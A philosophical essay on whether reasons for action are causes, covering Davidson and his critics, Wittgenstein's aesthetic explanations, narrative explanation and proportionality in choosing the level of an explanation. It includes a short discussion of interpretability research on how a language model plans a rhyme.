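In the early 1960s many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On their view, this sentence did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Many of them followed Ludwig Wittgenstein, and *One Fell Swoop* (Sandis 2015) describes their shared suspicion of attempts to understand people on the model of natural science.

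Donald Davidson overturned this consensus with *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). His central argument, as Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, reconstructs it, goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent who acts for a reason has a pro-attitude (a desire, a sense of duty or some other favourable attitude) towards acts with a certain property, and believes that this act, under some description, has that property. Davidson called this pair a primary reason.
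2. A person can have a primary reason for an act, and perform the act, without performing it for that reason.
3. So "she did it because she had the reason" states more than "she had the reason and she did it".
4. The best account available of what "because" adds is that the reason caused the act.
5. Therefore, the primary reason for which someone acts is a cause of the act.

Suppose the writer also likes to save paper, and knows that without the last line her letter will fit on one sheet. She then has two primary reasons for striking it out, and either would make the deletion sensible. If she strikes it out only to spare her brother, something must distinguish the reason she acted on from the one she merely had. According to Davidson, the difference is that only her wish to spare him caused the deletion. In terms of interventions, making the line kind would have led her to keep it, but giving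 her a sheet long enough for the whole letter would not.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which is an inference to the best explanation. Davidson in effect challenged his opponents to find a better account of "because", and if they can, the argument fails.

His claim is also more modest than it may sound. On Kietzmann's reading, Davidson thought that a desire explains an act much as solubility explains why a sugar cube dissolved in coffee. Solubility is not an event, but the explanation implies that some event, such as dropping the cube into the cup, caused it to dissolve. Similarly, a desire combines with an event, such as the onset of a belief, to explain an act. He thought that a strict law must cover that event and the act it causes under some description, but nobody needs to know the law, and it need not mention desires or beliefs.

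This helped him answer his opponents, who often argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas a desire to strike out a line is logically connected with striking it out. Davidson replied that how we describe two events affects whether they are logically connected, but not whether one caused the other. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the event it calls the cause still started the fire.

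### The climber who lets go

The best-known difficulty for this account is an example Davidson himself published ten years later. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. His wish and his belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens.

The climber has a primary reason for loosening his grip, and it causes his grip to loosen. But he does not let go for that reason, because he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call cases like this deviant causal chains. Asking what would have happened without the wish to be rid of the weight does not distinguish the frightened climber from one who drops his companion on purpose. Either might have held on without that wish, so it is a cause in both cases.

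The climber's reason causes the outcome although he does not act on it, so causing an act is not enough to make a reason the one the agent acts on. A reason may still have to cause an act for the agent to act on it, but the example weakens Davidson's argument for this conclusion. He appealed to causation to distinguish the reason a person acts on from a reason he merely has, and causation alone does not distinguish them.

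Davidson concluded that a reason must cause the act "in the right way", perhaps through a course of practical reasoning, but he despaired of spelling out that way. Singh notes that some recent causalists appeal to dispositions. They might say that the climber who lets go on purpose is exercising an ability to respond to considerations. If someone shouted that letting go would drag him down too, he would tighten his grip, whereas the frightened climber's fingers might go on slipping. This account seems to pick out the right cases, but a critic can object that it relies on the idea of responding to a consideration as a reason, which is what Davidson hoped causation would explain.

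### "Because" without a cause

Anscombe thought that any causal connection Davidson could find would be the wrong one, because one could still ask whether the agent acted for the sake of the end. She thought the mistake was to treat the reason and the act as separate things and then look for something to join them. Singh gives the example of waving to get someone's attention. A causalist says that a desire and a belief cause the waving. On Singh's reading of Anscombe, the person waves for that reason because, in waving, she understands herself to be getting the other person's attention. Her understanding is part of what makes the movement that action, so there is no causal chain between reason and act that could go wrong.

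Kietzmann uses this idea to answer Davidson's challenge. People usually know what they are doing, and why, without watching themselves. Anscombe called this practical knowledge and explained it by comparing a man's shopping list with the list a detective makes while following him. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list, but if the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he bought. Practical knowledge is like the shopper's list because it sets a standard that the act may fail to meet. According to Kietzmann, the reason a person acts on is the one that is part of this knowledge. The writer may know that her letter will now fit on one sheet, but she understands what she is doing as sparing her brother.

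Davidson denied that people always have such knowledge. A man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may be making them intentionally without being confident that he is succeeding. Kietzmann replies that such cases are marginal, and that "he is making ten copies" can be true of someone whose first attempt fails, if he can try again. This reply is weaker when he has only one attempt. Singh also mentions an argument that accounts on which the agent's understanding shapes the act can face a mismatch like the climber's, so Anscombe may not fully avoid the problem.

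Self-deception is harder for this answer to handle, because the reason an agent thinks he is acting on may not be the one he acts on. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to Betty and sincerely thinks he is helping a friend, when his real motive is to appear generous.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave an answer that applies to Adrian's case. He held that the reason a person acted on is the one that best fits his character, his opinions and the rest of his conduct. Ideally, the person can also accept it himself, and the usual way to find it is to ask him. If he later gives up a self-deceived account, von Wright thought, he has reinterpreted facts that were already there in a way that fits his life better, rather than discovered a hidden cause.

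Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, finds a similar view in Wittgenstein. In a lecture, Wittgenstein imagined walking by a river with a student, Taylor, who suddenly stretches out his arm and pushes him in. Taylor says he was pointing at something, but another explanation is that he subconsciously hated his teacher. We would accept Taylor's account if there was a church steeple in view, he had never seemed unfriendly and he usually told the truth. We can decide whether to accept it without tracing what caused his arm to move. Kietzmann adds that Davidson's own theory of interpretation works in much the same way. An interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make the most sense of a person's behaviour as a whole, and does so without using the claim that the best-fitting reason is also a cause.

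This is a good account of how people find out one another's reasons, but it may not settle what makes a particular reason the one someone acted on. William Child, whose objection Queloz discusses, points out that a birdwatcher can tell a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and how sustained it is, but it is a garden warbler's song because a garden warbler produced it. Queloz replies that the comparison shows only that there could be a causal difference behind our judgments about reasons, while Davidson needed to show that there must be one.

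The disagreement matters most when the evidence can't settle which reason the agent acted on. Suppose the writer has always been considerate and thrifty, and cannot say which concern made her strike out the line. A causalist can hold that only one did, even if nobody will know which. Wittgenstein thought that two quite different explanations of an act could both be correct. Von Wright went further and said, admitting that he was exaggerating, that an explanation of this kind is neither true nor false. That is hard to accept here, because there seems to be a fact about whether she would have kept a kinder line, and that fact seems to bear on why she struck this one out.

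### Positions between the two sides

Alvarez distinguishes the claim that reasons are causes from the claim that explanations that give an agent's reasons are causal explanations. One can accept either claim without accepting the other.

Queloz denies that reasons are causes but accepts that reason-giving explanations are a special kind of causal explanation. The writer's reason, that the line would hurt her brother, is something she believed, not an event that could make her pen move. But the fact that she believed it can still belong to a causal explanation, just as "the glass broke because it was fragile" is a causal explanation even though the blow, not the fragility, caused the break. Her belief helps to explain why rereading the line led her to cross it out. On this view, Davidson's opponents can keep most of what they say about how we interpret people.

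Queloz argues, without relying on the problem of two reasons, that reason-giving explanations are causal. They explain why something happened, and causalists hold that only causal explanations can do that. An opponent who denies the first premise must say that the writer's reason does not explain why the deletion happened, which seems wrong. The alternative is to deny the second premise and accept that some events can be explained without mentioning their causes. Causalists reply that we can always ask why such an event happened when and how it did.

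The philosopher Mark Risjord takes the opposite combination. He argues that reasons are causes, as Davidson said, but that citing them as reasons does not give a causal explanation. Van Fraassen's account of why-questions suggests one way to understand this: the same belief can both produce an act and show what counted in favor of it, and a request for someone's reason is about the second relation. The position makes good sense of the climber, whose wish explains what loosened his grip but not why he chose to let go, since he made no such choice. It is less clear how the position deals with the writer's two reasons. Both counted in favor of the deletion, so that relation alone does not determine which one she acted on.

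Hieronymi tries to describe reason-giving explanation in a way that both sides could accept. When someone acts for a reason, she takes certain considerations to settle the question of whether to act. In doing so she forms an intention, which she then carries out. The fact that all this happened explains the act. The frightened climber never settled the question of whether to let go, so he did not act for a reason. The writer settled the question of the last line by thinking of her brother, not the paper. In Erin's case, the explanation is a fact about what she took to settle the question, so it can be true even though the meeting was not over.

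The account is deliberately thin, and Hieronymi calls it embarrassingly simple. It leaves others to explain what settling a question consists in and how an intention moves a hand, which is largely why it is neutral about causes. Hieronymi compares it to saying that Erin won a match by earning more points than her opponent. This may be obvious, but a fuller explanation of her win would have to explain how she earned more points. Similarly, finding the neural causes of the writer's deletion would explain her acting for a reason only if those causes amounted to her settling the question.

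Alvarez gives another reason for caution about neuroscience. Davidson hoped to fit reasons into the physical world by identifying mental events with brain events, which cause bodily movements. But "bodily movement" can mean either a person's raising her arm or her arm's going up. Neurons cause the arm to go up. Alvarez argues that raising it is the person's causing it to go up, and that causing an event is different from the event itself. If she is right, a complete account of the writer's motor neurons would explain why her hand moved but not why she struck out the line. Davidson rejected this distinction for simple acts and thought that raising one's arm and the arm's rising were the same event.

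### Acts with no further purpose

Some intentional acts don't seem to have an operative reason. Rosalind Hursthouse called them arational in *Arational Actions* (1991), and her examples include jumping for joy, ruffling someone's hair out of affection and kicking a car that won't start. In another of her examples, Jane, in a wave of hatred for Joan, gouges out the eyes in Joan's photograph. Jane does this knowingly and intentionally, but she doesn't believe it will hurt Joan, and she need not be doing it to feel better. "Because she hates Joan" is a good answer to why she did it, but it doesn't give a consideration that Jane took to favour damaging the photograph.

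A defender of Davidson can still construct a primary reason: Jane wanted to gouge out the eyes in the picture, and she believed that digging in her nails would do it. This explains how her finger movements served what she wanted, but not what she saw in doing such a thing, which Davidson also expected a reason to show. Anscombe's approach accommodates Jane's act more easily, because Anscombe's question "why?" also applies to acts done for no particular reason, and because she allowed motives that explain an act by putting it in a certain light. Singh suggests that acts done for no reason may still be intelligible in some sense, and so need not count as arational. Someone who acts just because something looks or sounds right may also have no further purpose, but she can usually point to what she saw or heard.

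### What each side asks of an answer

Both sides agree that the answer "She struck out the line because it would hurt her brother" is true only if the writer believed the line would hurt him and saw that as a reason to strike it out. A causalist also requires that her belief and her concern for her brother helped to cause the deletion in the right way. If a wish to save paper moved her instead, the answer is false, however sincerely she gives it or however well it fits her character.

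For a non-causalist, the answer must capture what she understood herself to be doing and fit with what else she has said and done. Evidence about what she would have done with a kinder line is relevant because it is part of the pattern an interpreter has to make sense of. A discovery about her neurons could not by itself show that she had a different reason. In ordinary life, the same answer nearly always meets both the causalist and the non-causalist standard. But an answer can meet only the non-causalist standard when a person's account of herself is sincere and coherent but she would have acted the same way without the reason she gives. The standards are also hard to compare when it is unclear whether the agent understands what it is doing, which philosophers dispute about machines.

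## Aesthetic explanations

A writer may sense that something is wrong with the end of her letter but be unable to say what. Wittgenstein discussed this kind of puzzlement with a few students in Cambridge in the summer of 1938, and their notes survive as the *Lectures on Aesthetics*. He told them that neither the causes of an aesthetic impression nor statistics about how people react would resolve the puzzlement.

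In 1912, Wittgenstein and his friend David Pinsent ran experiments on when people hear accents in a perfectly regular series of beats, such as a metronome's (Schroeder, 2019, *Wittgenstein on Aesthetics and Philosophy*). By 1933 he was calling the experiments useless.

### What a survey would leave unanswered

In Shakespeare's *Macbeth*, someone knocks at the castle gate just after the murder of King Duncan. The essayist Thomas De Quincey wrote in 1823 that ever since he was a boy the knocking had made the murder seem more awful and solemn to him, and that for years he could not see why. *‘Too ridiculous for words’* (Schroeder, 2017) uses this case to explain what Wittgenstein meant by an aesthetic explanation. A psychologist studying the effect would have to test many people, but De Quincey wanted to understand his own reaction. He would have been just as puzzled if the knocking had affected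 nobody else in this way.

Causal questions can also concern a single person. Someone who gets a headache from a certain food may want to know why, and the answer will name an ingredient and a bodily process she knew nothing about. De Quincey, by contrast, made sense of his reaction to the play by arranging events he already knew. He eventually concluded that the murder had to seem cut off from ordinary human life. The knocking is the first sign that ordinary life has started again, and it makes the audience feel how completely it had stopped.

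Statistics are even less help to someone who wants to know what is good about a thing. In the 1870s the psychologist Gustav Fechner reported that most people preferred rectangles whose sides were in the golden ratio, about 1.618 to 1, but Holger Höge found no clear preference for it in 1997. As Schroeder points out, even if the preference were well established, it would give people who like other rectangles no reason to change their minds.

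### Comparison, redescription and the "click"

Wittgenstein thought that people in these cases want a comparison, a grouping of similar cases, or a further description of the thing itself. Schroeder suggests that if Tchaikovsky's Sixth Symphony strikes a listener as pretentious, a critic might point to dramatic phrases that do not follow from what came before and lead to nothing afterwards. A phrase that seems oddly familiar may stop being puzzling when someone compares it to the step from a premise to a conclusion.

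Some of these explanations need few words or none. A good tailor may just make a chalk mark on the cloth and alter it later. Wittgenstein was moderately bored by the odes of the German poet Klopstock until he read them with the metre stressed abnormally hard. Then he saw why Klopstock had printed the metre in front of his poems.

The friend who told the writer that her letter seemed to end twice was also giving a further description of the page. She could have compared the last line to a guest who says goodbye, leaves, and then knocks again to mention one more thing. Or she could have read the ending aloud with the line, without it, and with a longer line in its place. If a survey had found that most readers preferred the shorter letter, the writer would have learned that others agreed with her friend, but not what they had noticed in the ending.

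Wittgenstein's test of whether such an explanation is correct is the puzzled person's acceptance of it. People often say that something clicked when they accepted an explanation. Wittgenstein thought this simile was misleading, because "really there is nothing that clicks or that fits anything". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein’s Aesthetics* explains the contrast he had in mind. A patient having an eye test may wait for two pointers to line up, and she knows beforehand what that would look like, whereas a listener usually cannot specify in advance what would satisfy her. So the click does not certify the explanation, and acceptance shows in what the person does next. Wittgenstein said the important thing about his own experience with Klopstock's poems was that he read them again and again, in a different way, and told other people to read them like that.

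### Three things called an aesthetic explanation

People can mean several things by an aesthetic explanation of an act. One is that the agent acted for an aesthetic reason, as when a writer struck out a line because it broke the rhythm. This is an ordinary reason-giving explanation in which the reason happens to be about sound. The explanation is false if she never noticed the rhythm.

People who call an explanation aesthetic may instead mean an account of how the act fits a style, a character or a story. A critic could observe that this writer's letters always close on a long sentence, and that the short line was out of place in one of them. The critic could be right even if the writer was thinking only of her brother. Finally, people sometimes call an explanation aesthetic because it is itself beautiful, often for its simplicity. An explanation of how her motor neurons work could be beautiful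 in this way. Only the account of how the act fits a style, a character or a story is the kind of answer Wittgenstein described.

### How a story makes an act intelligible

Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, asks what people understand when they understand a story. He argues against the view that a story explains events by giving their causes, as in E. M. Forster's example of a queen who dies of grief after the king dies. In Velleman's counterexample, taken from Aristotle, a statue of Mitys falls on Mitys's murderer and kills him. This is a good story even if the statue fell by accident.

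Velleman thinks the audience's feelings connect the events in the story. The murder makes people indignant, and the murderer's death satisfies their indignation. On his account, a description of events is a story if it reliably arouses emotions in its audience and resolves them. Fear can start such a sequence of emotions but cannot end it, because it drives people to do something about the danger. Grief can end one, because it responds to a permanent loss and does not prompt further action. When the story is over, the audience has a settled attitude to the whole series of events but may not know how they came about.

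Velleman warns that people mistake this emotional closure for intellectual closure. They also tend to believe whichever account seems to explain more, so they can come to believe a well-shaped story without good reason. He adds that lawyers who persuade juries with stories may be relying on this mistake.

One of his examples shows how easily this could happen with a question about someone's motives. The Persians defeated the Egyptian king Psammenitus and made him watch their triumphal procession. He stood motionless as his daughter passed dressed as a maid and his son passed on the way to execution. But when he saw an old servant among the prisoners, he beat his head in grief. In Walter Benjamin's retelling, nobody says why. Montaigne thought the king was already so full of grief that the smallest addition made him overflow. Benjamin suggested that the king was unmoved by his children's fate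 because it was his own, or that seeing the servant let him relax and the grief he had held in broke out. Each suggestion completes the story and seems right while one is reading it, so seeming right doesn't help us choose between them.

The same thing can happen with the letter. Suppose a cousin says that the writer struck out the last line to give up the last word, which she had insisted on in every quarrel with her brother since they were children. This explanation is lovely, but it would be just as lovely if she had only wanted to fit the letter onto one sheet. The cousin may have described well what the deletion means in the family's history, but to show that this is why she made it, he would need evidence that the old quarrels influenced her decision.

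### Whether it is a causal hypothesis in disguise

In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a man feels vaguely dissatisfied with the front of a building and then realises that the door is too low. Schroeder, citing the philosopher Malcolm Budd, considers the objection that the man's explanation is really a hypothesis about what caused his dissatisfaction. If so, a psychologist could test it by raising the door. Wittgenstein separated reasons from causes generally, as Queloz (2017) describes in *Two Orders of Things*, but the objection has force whether or not he was right to do so.

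Schroeder replies that the man has replaced a vague impression with a precise one, not guessed at the cause of his earlier feeling. Even if the building had caused his unease by unconsciously reminding him of something in his past, the door would still look too low to him. He also isn't predicting that he would like the building better with a higher door, since something else might then bother him even more.

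This is a good defence of "the door is too low", but not of "the low door is what was bothering me", which is a causal claim that an experiment could refute. Critics often make such claims, and De Quincey's question was partly of this kind. If he had seen a production with thunder in place of the knocking, and the murder had seemed just as awful, he would have had some reason to doubt his explanation, because thunder is not a sign of ordinary life starting again. He could still have heard the knocking as the return of ordinary life. Schroeder holds that in such cases whatever seems right to the person is right. That is plausible about how the knocking sounded to De Quincey once he had his answer, but much less plausible about what had been affecting him since boyhood.

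An experimenter could test whether the abrupt rhythm of the letter's ending bothers readers by giving some the original and others a longer last line with the same meaning. If both groups found the ending equally jarring, the rhythm would probably not be the cause. But the result could not replace listening to the line.

### "Why did they do it?" and "Why does it trouble us?"

The philosopher Frank Cioffi came to think that admirers of Wittgenstein, including himself, had not kept these questions apart. His *Wittgenstein's Non-Explanatory 'Craving', 'Discomforts' and 'Satisfactions'* discusses Wittgenstein's remarks on James Frazer, an anthropologist who tried to explain rituals such as the one at Nemi, in Italy, where a man became priest by killing the previous one. Wittgenstein wrote that we need only put together in the right way what we already know, and the satisfaction we hoped to get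 from an explanation will come on its own.

Cioffi argues that this replaces the question "Why did they do it?" with "Why does it trouble us?" Comparing the killing with other rituals may help someone understand why it disturbs them, but it cannot show whether people killed the priest to keep the land fertile. Similarly, finding out whether the Aztecs sacrificed people for nutritional, political or psychological reasons requires evidence about the Aztecs.

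He does not think that asking for a cause is always confused, even when the question is about an experience. Roses may smell pleasant because their scent evolved to attract insects, but most people enjoying the smell aren't interested in that. If they want anything more, it may be a comparison like Baudelaire's, who called certain perfumes "mellow as oboes, green as fields".

Cioffi also describes an act of his own that comparison helped him understand. While visiting his wife in hospital he passed two other patients, and on his next visit he learned that both had died. He crossed himself, although he had lost his faith decades before. The gesture puzzled him less when he compared it with the many rituals that people perform without any underlying belief. Crossing himself had acknowledged the deaths in a way that nothing in his secular life could. Even here the comparison did not fully explain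 the act, since he had that particular gesture available only because of his religious upbringing.

The writer's brother could easily confuse the two questions. He can still read the line his sister crossed out, and he may ask why she crossed it out when he wants to understand why seeing it crossed out moves him so much. Her reason would answer the question he asked, but the cousin's story about the last word might help him with the other one, even if it is wrong about her.

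### Assent that someone has been talked into

People accept bad explanations, especially from someone confident or flattering. Wittgenstein's criterion would be worthless if any "yes" were enough.

But someone can agree with what a critic says without hearing what the critic hears. Rubio Marco objects to treating aesthetic understanding as a matter of persuasion because the aim is to get someone to perceive the thing under a certain aspect, and singing or whistling a tune in the right way may achieve this when talking does not. If the writer believes her friend that the letter ends twice but cannot hear it, she has taken the explanation on trust. According to Schroeder, Wittgenstein also expected a person with cultivated taste to have detailed knowledge of the subject, a feel for its conventions and consistent judgement. Such a person can find the fault in the letter again without help, or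 notice it in another letter.

These requirements rule out empty agreement, but a persuasive friend may also change how the line sounds to the writer. Suppose the writer had no complaint about the ending until her friend spoke, and now she cannot read it without hearing two endings. The friend's description fits her present impression partly because it helped create that impression. This is harmless if she wanted to hear her letter better. But if she wants to know what made her uneasy last week, her agreement today is only evidence of the cause, and perhaps weak evidence.

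Assent is a still weaker test of why someone acted. A reader who accepts the cousin's story shows only that it satisfies him. The writer's own acceptance counts for more, but she might well prefer a story about generosity to one about saving paper, and experiments on the feeling of understanding give other reasons for caution. Assent can reasonably settle how something now strikes the person who gives it, but not what produced a past impression or moved someone to act.

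### Why the line ends in "rabbit"

When a language model writes verse, a critic's answer can be compared directly with the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, also studied how it completes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Since the model writes one word at a time, it might otherwise have composed most of the line before looking for a rhyme.

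They tested this by intervening at that point. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated features for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. So the model had selected its rhyme word in advance, and this influenced how it wrote the rest of the line. This is the right kind of answer for someone who wants to know what inside the model made it write "rabbit" rather than "habit".

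A critic would talk about the couplet. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it" on two syllables, so the rhyme does not favour either. But the carrot prepares the reader for "rabbit", which makes the man who grabbed it seem like a cartoon animal. If the line ended in "habit", the carrot could be any other food. The critic might also object that the line compares the man's hunger, rather than the man, to a starving rabbit, and that "starving" adds little after "hunger". The line sounds as if the writer already had the last word and needed something to put before it.

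That complaint agrees with what the researchers found but does not depend on it. A human poet who thought of the rabbit last could have written the same line, and it would sound just as padded. The carrot might also appear in both answers. If replacing it with a coin made the model write "habit", the carrot would be one of the causes of "rabbit". Even if the replacement made no difference, the carrot would still prepare a reader for the rabbit.

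The critic can say all this without supposing that the model has taste, because the words fit together on the page and the reader accepts or rejects the account. Saying "The model chose 'rabbit' because it suited the carrot" is different because it attributes an aesthetic reason to the model. The experiments show that the model selected the word early and that other words depended on it, but the same would be true of a simple program that picked a rhyme from a dictionary and then built a sentence to reach it.

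## When a true answer is at too low a level

A board has a round hole an inch across and a square hole an inch high. A rigid cube fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this example in "Philosophy and our Mental Life", an essay from the 1970s reprinted in Moser and Trout's *Contemporary Materialism* (1994). In principle, a physicist could describe every particle in the cube and the board, and calculate from the laws of physics that the cube's particles never get through the round hole. Putnam thought this calculation would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all.

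Geometry gives a much better explanation. The peg is 15/16 of an inch from side to side, so it fits the square hole. From corner to corner it is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is wider than the round hole. The peg and the board are both rigid, so neither gives way.

With enough computing power, someone could work out the peg's shape and rigidity from the positions of the particles and the forces between them. But the particle-level account doesn't show that only shape, size and rigidity matter. A steel peg of the same size would also stick, and a peg with sides of two-thirds of an inch would go through. Someone who had followed the calculation for one peg would have to do a new calculation for the next.

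### The pigeon that pecks at red

In the 1990s the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a condition called proportionality, which requires a cause to be just enough for its effect, with neither too much detail nor too little. In his example, a trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. When the trainer shows it a scarlet target, it pecks. We could say that it pecked because the target was scarlet or because the target was red, and the second answer seems better.

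Scarlet is one way of being red, and red is one way of being coloured. Philosophers call the more general property a determinable and the more specific one its determinate. As Woodward (2018) reports the condition in *Explanatory autonomy*, a property C is proportional to an effect E if and only if:

1. for any determinable C* of C, if C* had been present without C, E would not have happened; and
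2. for any determinate C′ of C, if C had been present without C′, E would still have happened.

"Red" is the right level of explanation for why the pigeon pecked at the scarlet target. "Scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at other shades of red, such as crimson, and "coloured" is too general, because it would not have pecked at other colours, such as blue.

Some philosophers think a causal claim must be proportional to be true. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* describes a picture that weighs 32 pounds and falls off the wall because its support can hold only 20. On this view, it is true that the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds, but false that it fell because it weighed 32. Woodward discusses a counterexample by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which Y depends on X and equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. Setting X to 3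 is more specific than the effect requires, but it would be absurd to deny that it made Y equal 6. Woodward therefore treats proportionality as a matter of degree, and uses it to compare how much true causal claims convey. On his view, the pigeon did peck because the target was scarlet, but this answer leaves out that other reds would have worked too.

### When extra detail makes no difference

Woodward calls low-level details "conditionally irrelevant" to an effect if changing them can change the effect, but not while the higher-level factors stay the same. Conditional irrelevance resembles screening off, which van Fraassen used to compare answers, but Woodward defines it by what would happen under interventions rather than by statistics.

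Suppose six patterns of activity in the writer's brain are equally likely as she rereads her letter, and in three of them she believes the last line will hurt her brother. Suppose also that a scientist could put her brain into any of these patterns and count how often she then strikes out the line. The table gives two possible sets of results.

| Brain pattern | Does she believe the line will hurt? | Probability of striking it out, if the pattern adds nothing to the belief | Probability of striking it out, if the pattern does add something |
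|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Take the results in which the pattern adds nothing. Before anyone knows her brain pattern, the probability that she strikes out the line is the average of the six, 0.55. Setting her brain to pattern 1 raises it to 0.9, so the pattern is relevant. But once we know that she believes the line will hurt, the pattern makes no further difference:

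*P(strikes it out | believes) = P(strikes it out | believes, pattern 1) = 0.9*

Patterns 2 and 3 would have led her to strike out the line just as often as pattern 1. Someone who heard only about pattern 1 could easily miss this and conclude that she would probably have kept the line without that pattern, since the average for the other five is 0.48.

In the last column, pattern 3 might be the one that occurs in her brain when she is too exhausted to act on her belief. The probability given her belief is now (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.7, and learning the pattern raises it to 0.9 or lowers it to 0.3. Her belief still matters, but the pattern now matters even when we know her belief.

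Higher-level explanations need more support than the fact that the same belief can take many physical forms, though philosophers often defend them on that basis. In the table, her belief takes three forms in both sets of results, but the form matters in only one set. Woodward makes the same point, and adds that details can be irrelevant to one effect and relevant to another. For example, patterns 1 and 2 might lead her to strike out the line equally often but with different pressure on the pen.

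Few real cases fit the definition perfectly, but Woodward gives a gas as an example of one that almost does. Once its temperature and similar variables are given, its large-scale behaviour hardly depends on the positions and momenta of its molecules. *Autonomy generalised* allows for cases in which the higher-level facts make only some of the details irrelevant.

Conditional irrelevance means that details can be left out, not that leaving them out makes an explanation better. Woodward imagines an explanation that lists every shade of colour and whether the pigeon would peck at it. He considers this less economical than "because it was red" but no worse, since it also shows exactly which colours matter. So the problem with the particle-level account of the peg is missing information rather than too much detail. Nobody has listed which arrangements of particles would go through the hole and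 which would not.

Woodward insists that people have to produce an explanation, even if one follows in principle from a theory they already have. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory that describes how electrons behave, and superconductivity presumably follows from that theory. Nobody had yet worked out what superconductivity depends on. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later did, and won a Nobel Prize for it.

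### Why low-level explanations of action seem unsatisfying

Many people feel that an account of someone's neurons does not really explain what she did. With proportionality and conditional irrelevance, one can turn this feeling into an argument:

1. Someone who asks why an agent acted wants to know what the act depended on.
2. A low-level answer describes the physical state that produced the act, without showing which features of that state the act depended on.
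3. Given what the agent believed and wanted, the remaining physical details made no difference to whether she acted.
4. So a low-level answer leaves out what the asker wanted to know, and most of what it contains is irrelevant to the question.

People who ask why an agent acted often want to know what the act depended on, but they don't always have the same kind of dependence in mind. A neurologist examining the writer's hand may well want to hear about motor neurons. Anscombe's followers would object that someone who asks for a reason is asking what the agent saw in the act, not what it depended on. Their objection makes it easier to conclude that an account of neurons is unsatisfactory, because it would then be the wrong kind of answer however well it identified the features that mattered.

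The claim that low-level answers do not show what the act depended on is true of a bare description of particles but false of many explanations that scientists give. Lindsey and colleagues worked with small components when they swapped Texas for California inside a language model, and the swap showed what the answer "Austin" depended on. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, distinguishes two meanings of "lower level". A lower-level account can describe the same cause more finely, as "scarlet" does for "red", or it can explain the mechanism, as a mechanic does when explaining how pressing a car's pedal makes it accelerate. She argues that a good account of the mechanism always answers more questions about what would have happened, because it also covers what would happen if a part failed. The argument about action therefore works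 only against answers that merely describe a physical state.

Whether the remaining physical details made a difference is an empirical question. They probably didn't if the writer was having an ordinary evening, and did if she was exhausted. A defender of the argument could legitimately add exhaustion to the list of things to hold fixed, but then a full explanation of what she did has to mention her exhaustion as well as her reason.

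So the argument leaves open whether neuroscience can explain actions, but it shows that an account of someone's neurons is unsatisfying when it does not pick out what made the difference, or when the asker wanted a different kind of answer.

### Whether the lower level does all the work

Jaegwon Kim raised a more radical problem in "The Myth of Nonreductive Materialism", which Moser and Trout also reprint. His opponents hold that mental states depend on physical states without being identical to them. Kim's objection, often called the exclusion argument, goes roughly like this:

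1. If a physical event, such as the movement of the writer's hand, has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Her belief is not identical to any physical state.
3. An event does not normally have two separate sufficient causes. Exceptions are rare, as when two bullets hit a man's heart at the same moment.
4. So the physical cause leaves nothing for her belief to do.

Kim thought that anyone who holds that beliefs cause anything has to give up the second premise and accept that beliefs are physical states. He did not conclude that beliefs have no effects.

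Yablo replies that the belief and the brain state are not competing causes. A target cannot be scarlet without being red, so its redness is not an additional cause in the way that the second bullet is. If a brain state is one way of having a belief, as scarlet is one way of being red, then the third premise does not apply. Philosophers dispute whether beliefs and brain states are related like this. According to *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Yablo even held that a mental cause sometimes excludes the physical one, because only the mental cause is proportional. Woodward allows both to be causes. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) mentions several authors who think that proportionality is too poorly defined to help with the problem.

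An interventionist can also ask how anyone would find out that a belief causes nothing. If the belief depends on the brain state, nobody can change the belief while keeping the brain state the same, so no such experiment can show that the belief has no effect. In the experiments that are possible, changing what the writer believes also changes her brain, and it does affect whether she strikes out the line. A defender of Kim could reply that this makes it too easy to be a cause. Franklin-Hall observes that on Woodward's account almost anything that can vary may count as a cause, so passing his test is little evidence about which level gives the best explanation.

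The dispute about causal work may not have a settled answer, but we can choose between explanations without one. Even if Kim is right that the particles in the peg do all the pushing, a rigid square peg still goes through the round hole only if its diagonal is less than an inch, and anyone who wants to know why this peg stuck needs that fact.

### Scarlet, cyan and tickling

Franklin-Hall mainly disputes the claim that proportionality favours the higher-level causes scientists normally cite. An earlier version of Woodward's condition required the possible states of the cause to match those of the effect one to one. Red and not-red match pecking and not pecking, but so do scarlet and cyan, a greenish blue, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan. So the condition gave no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet".

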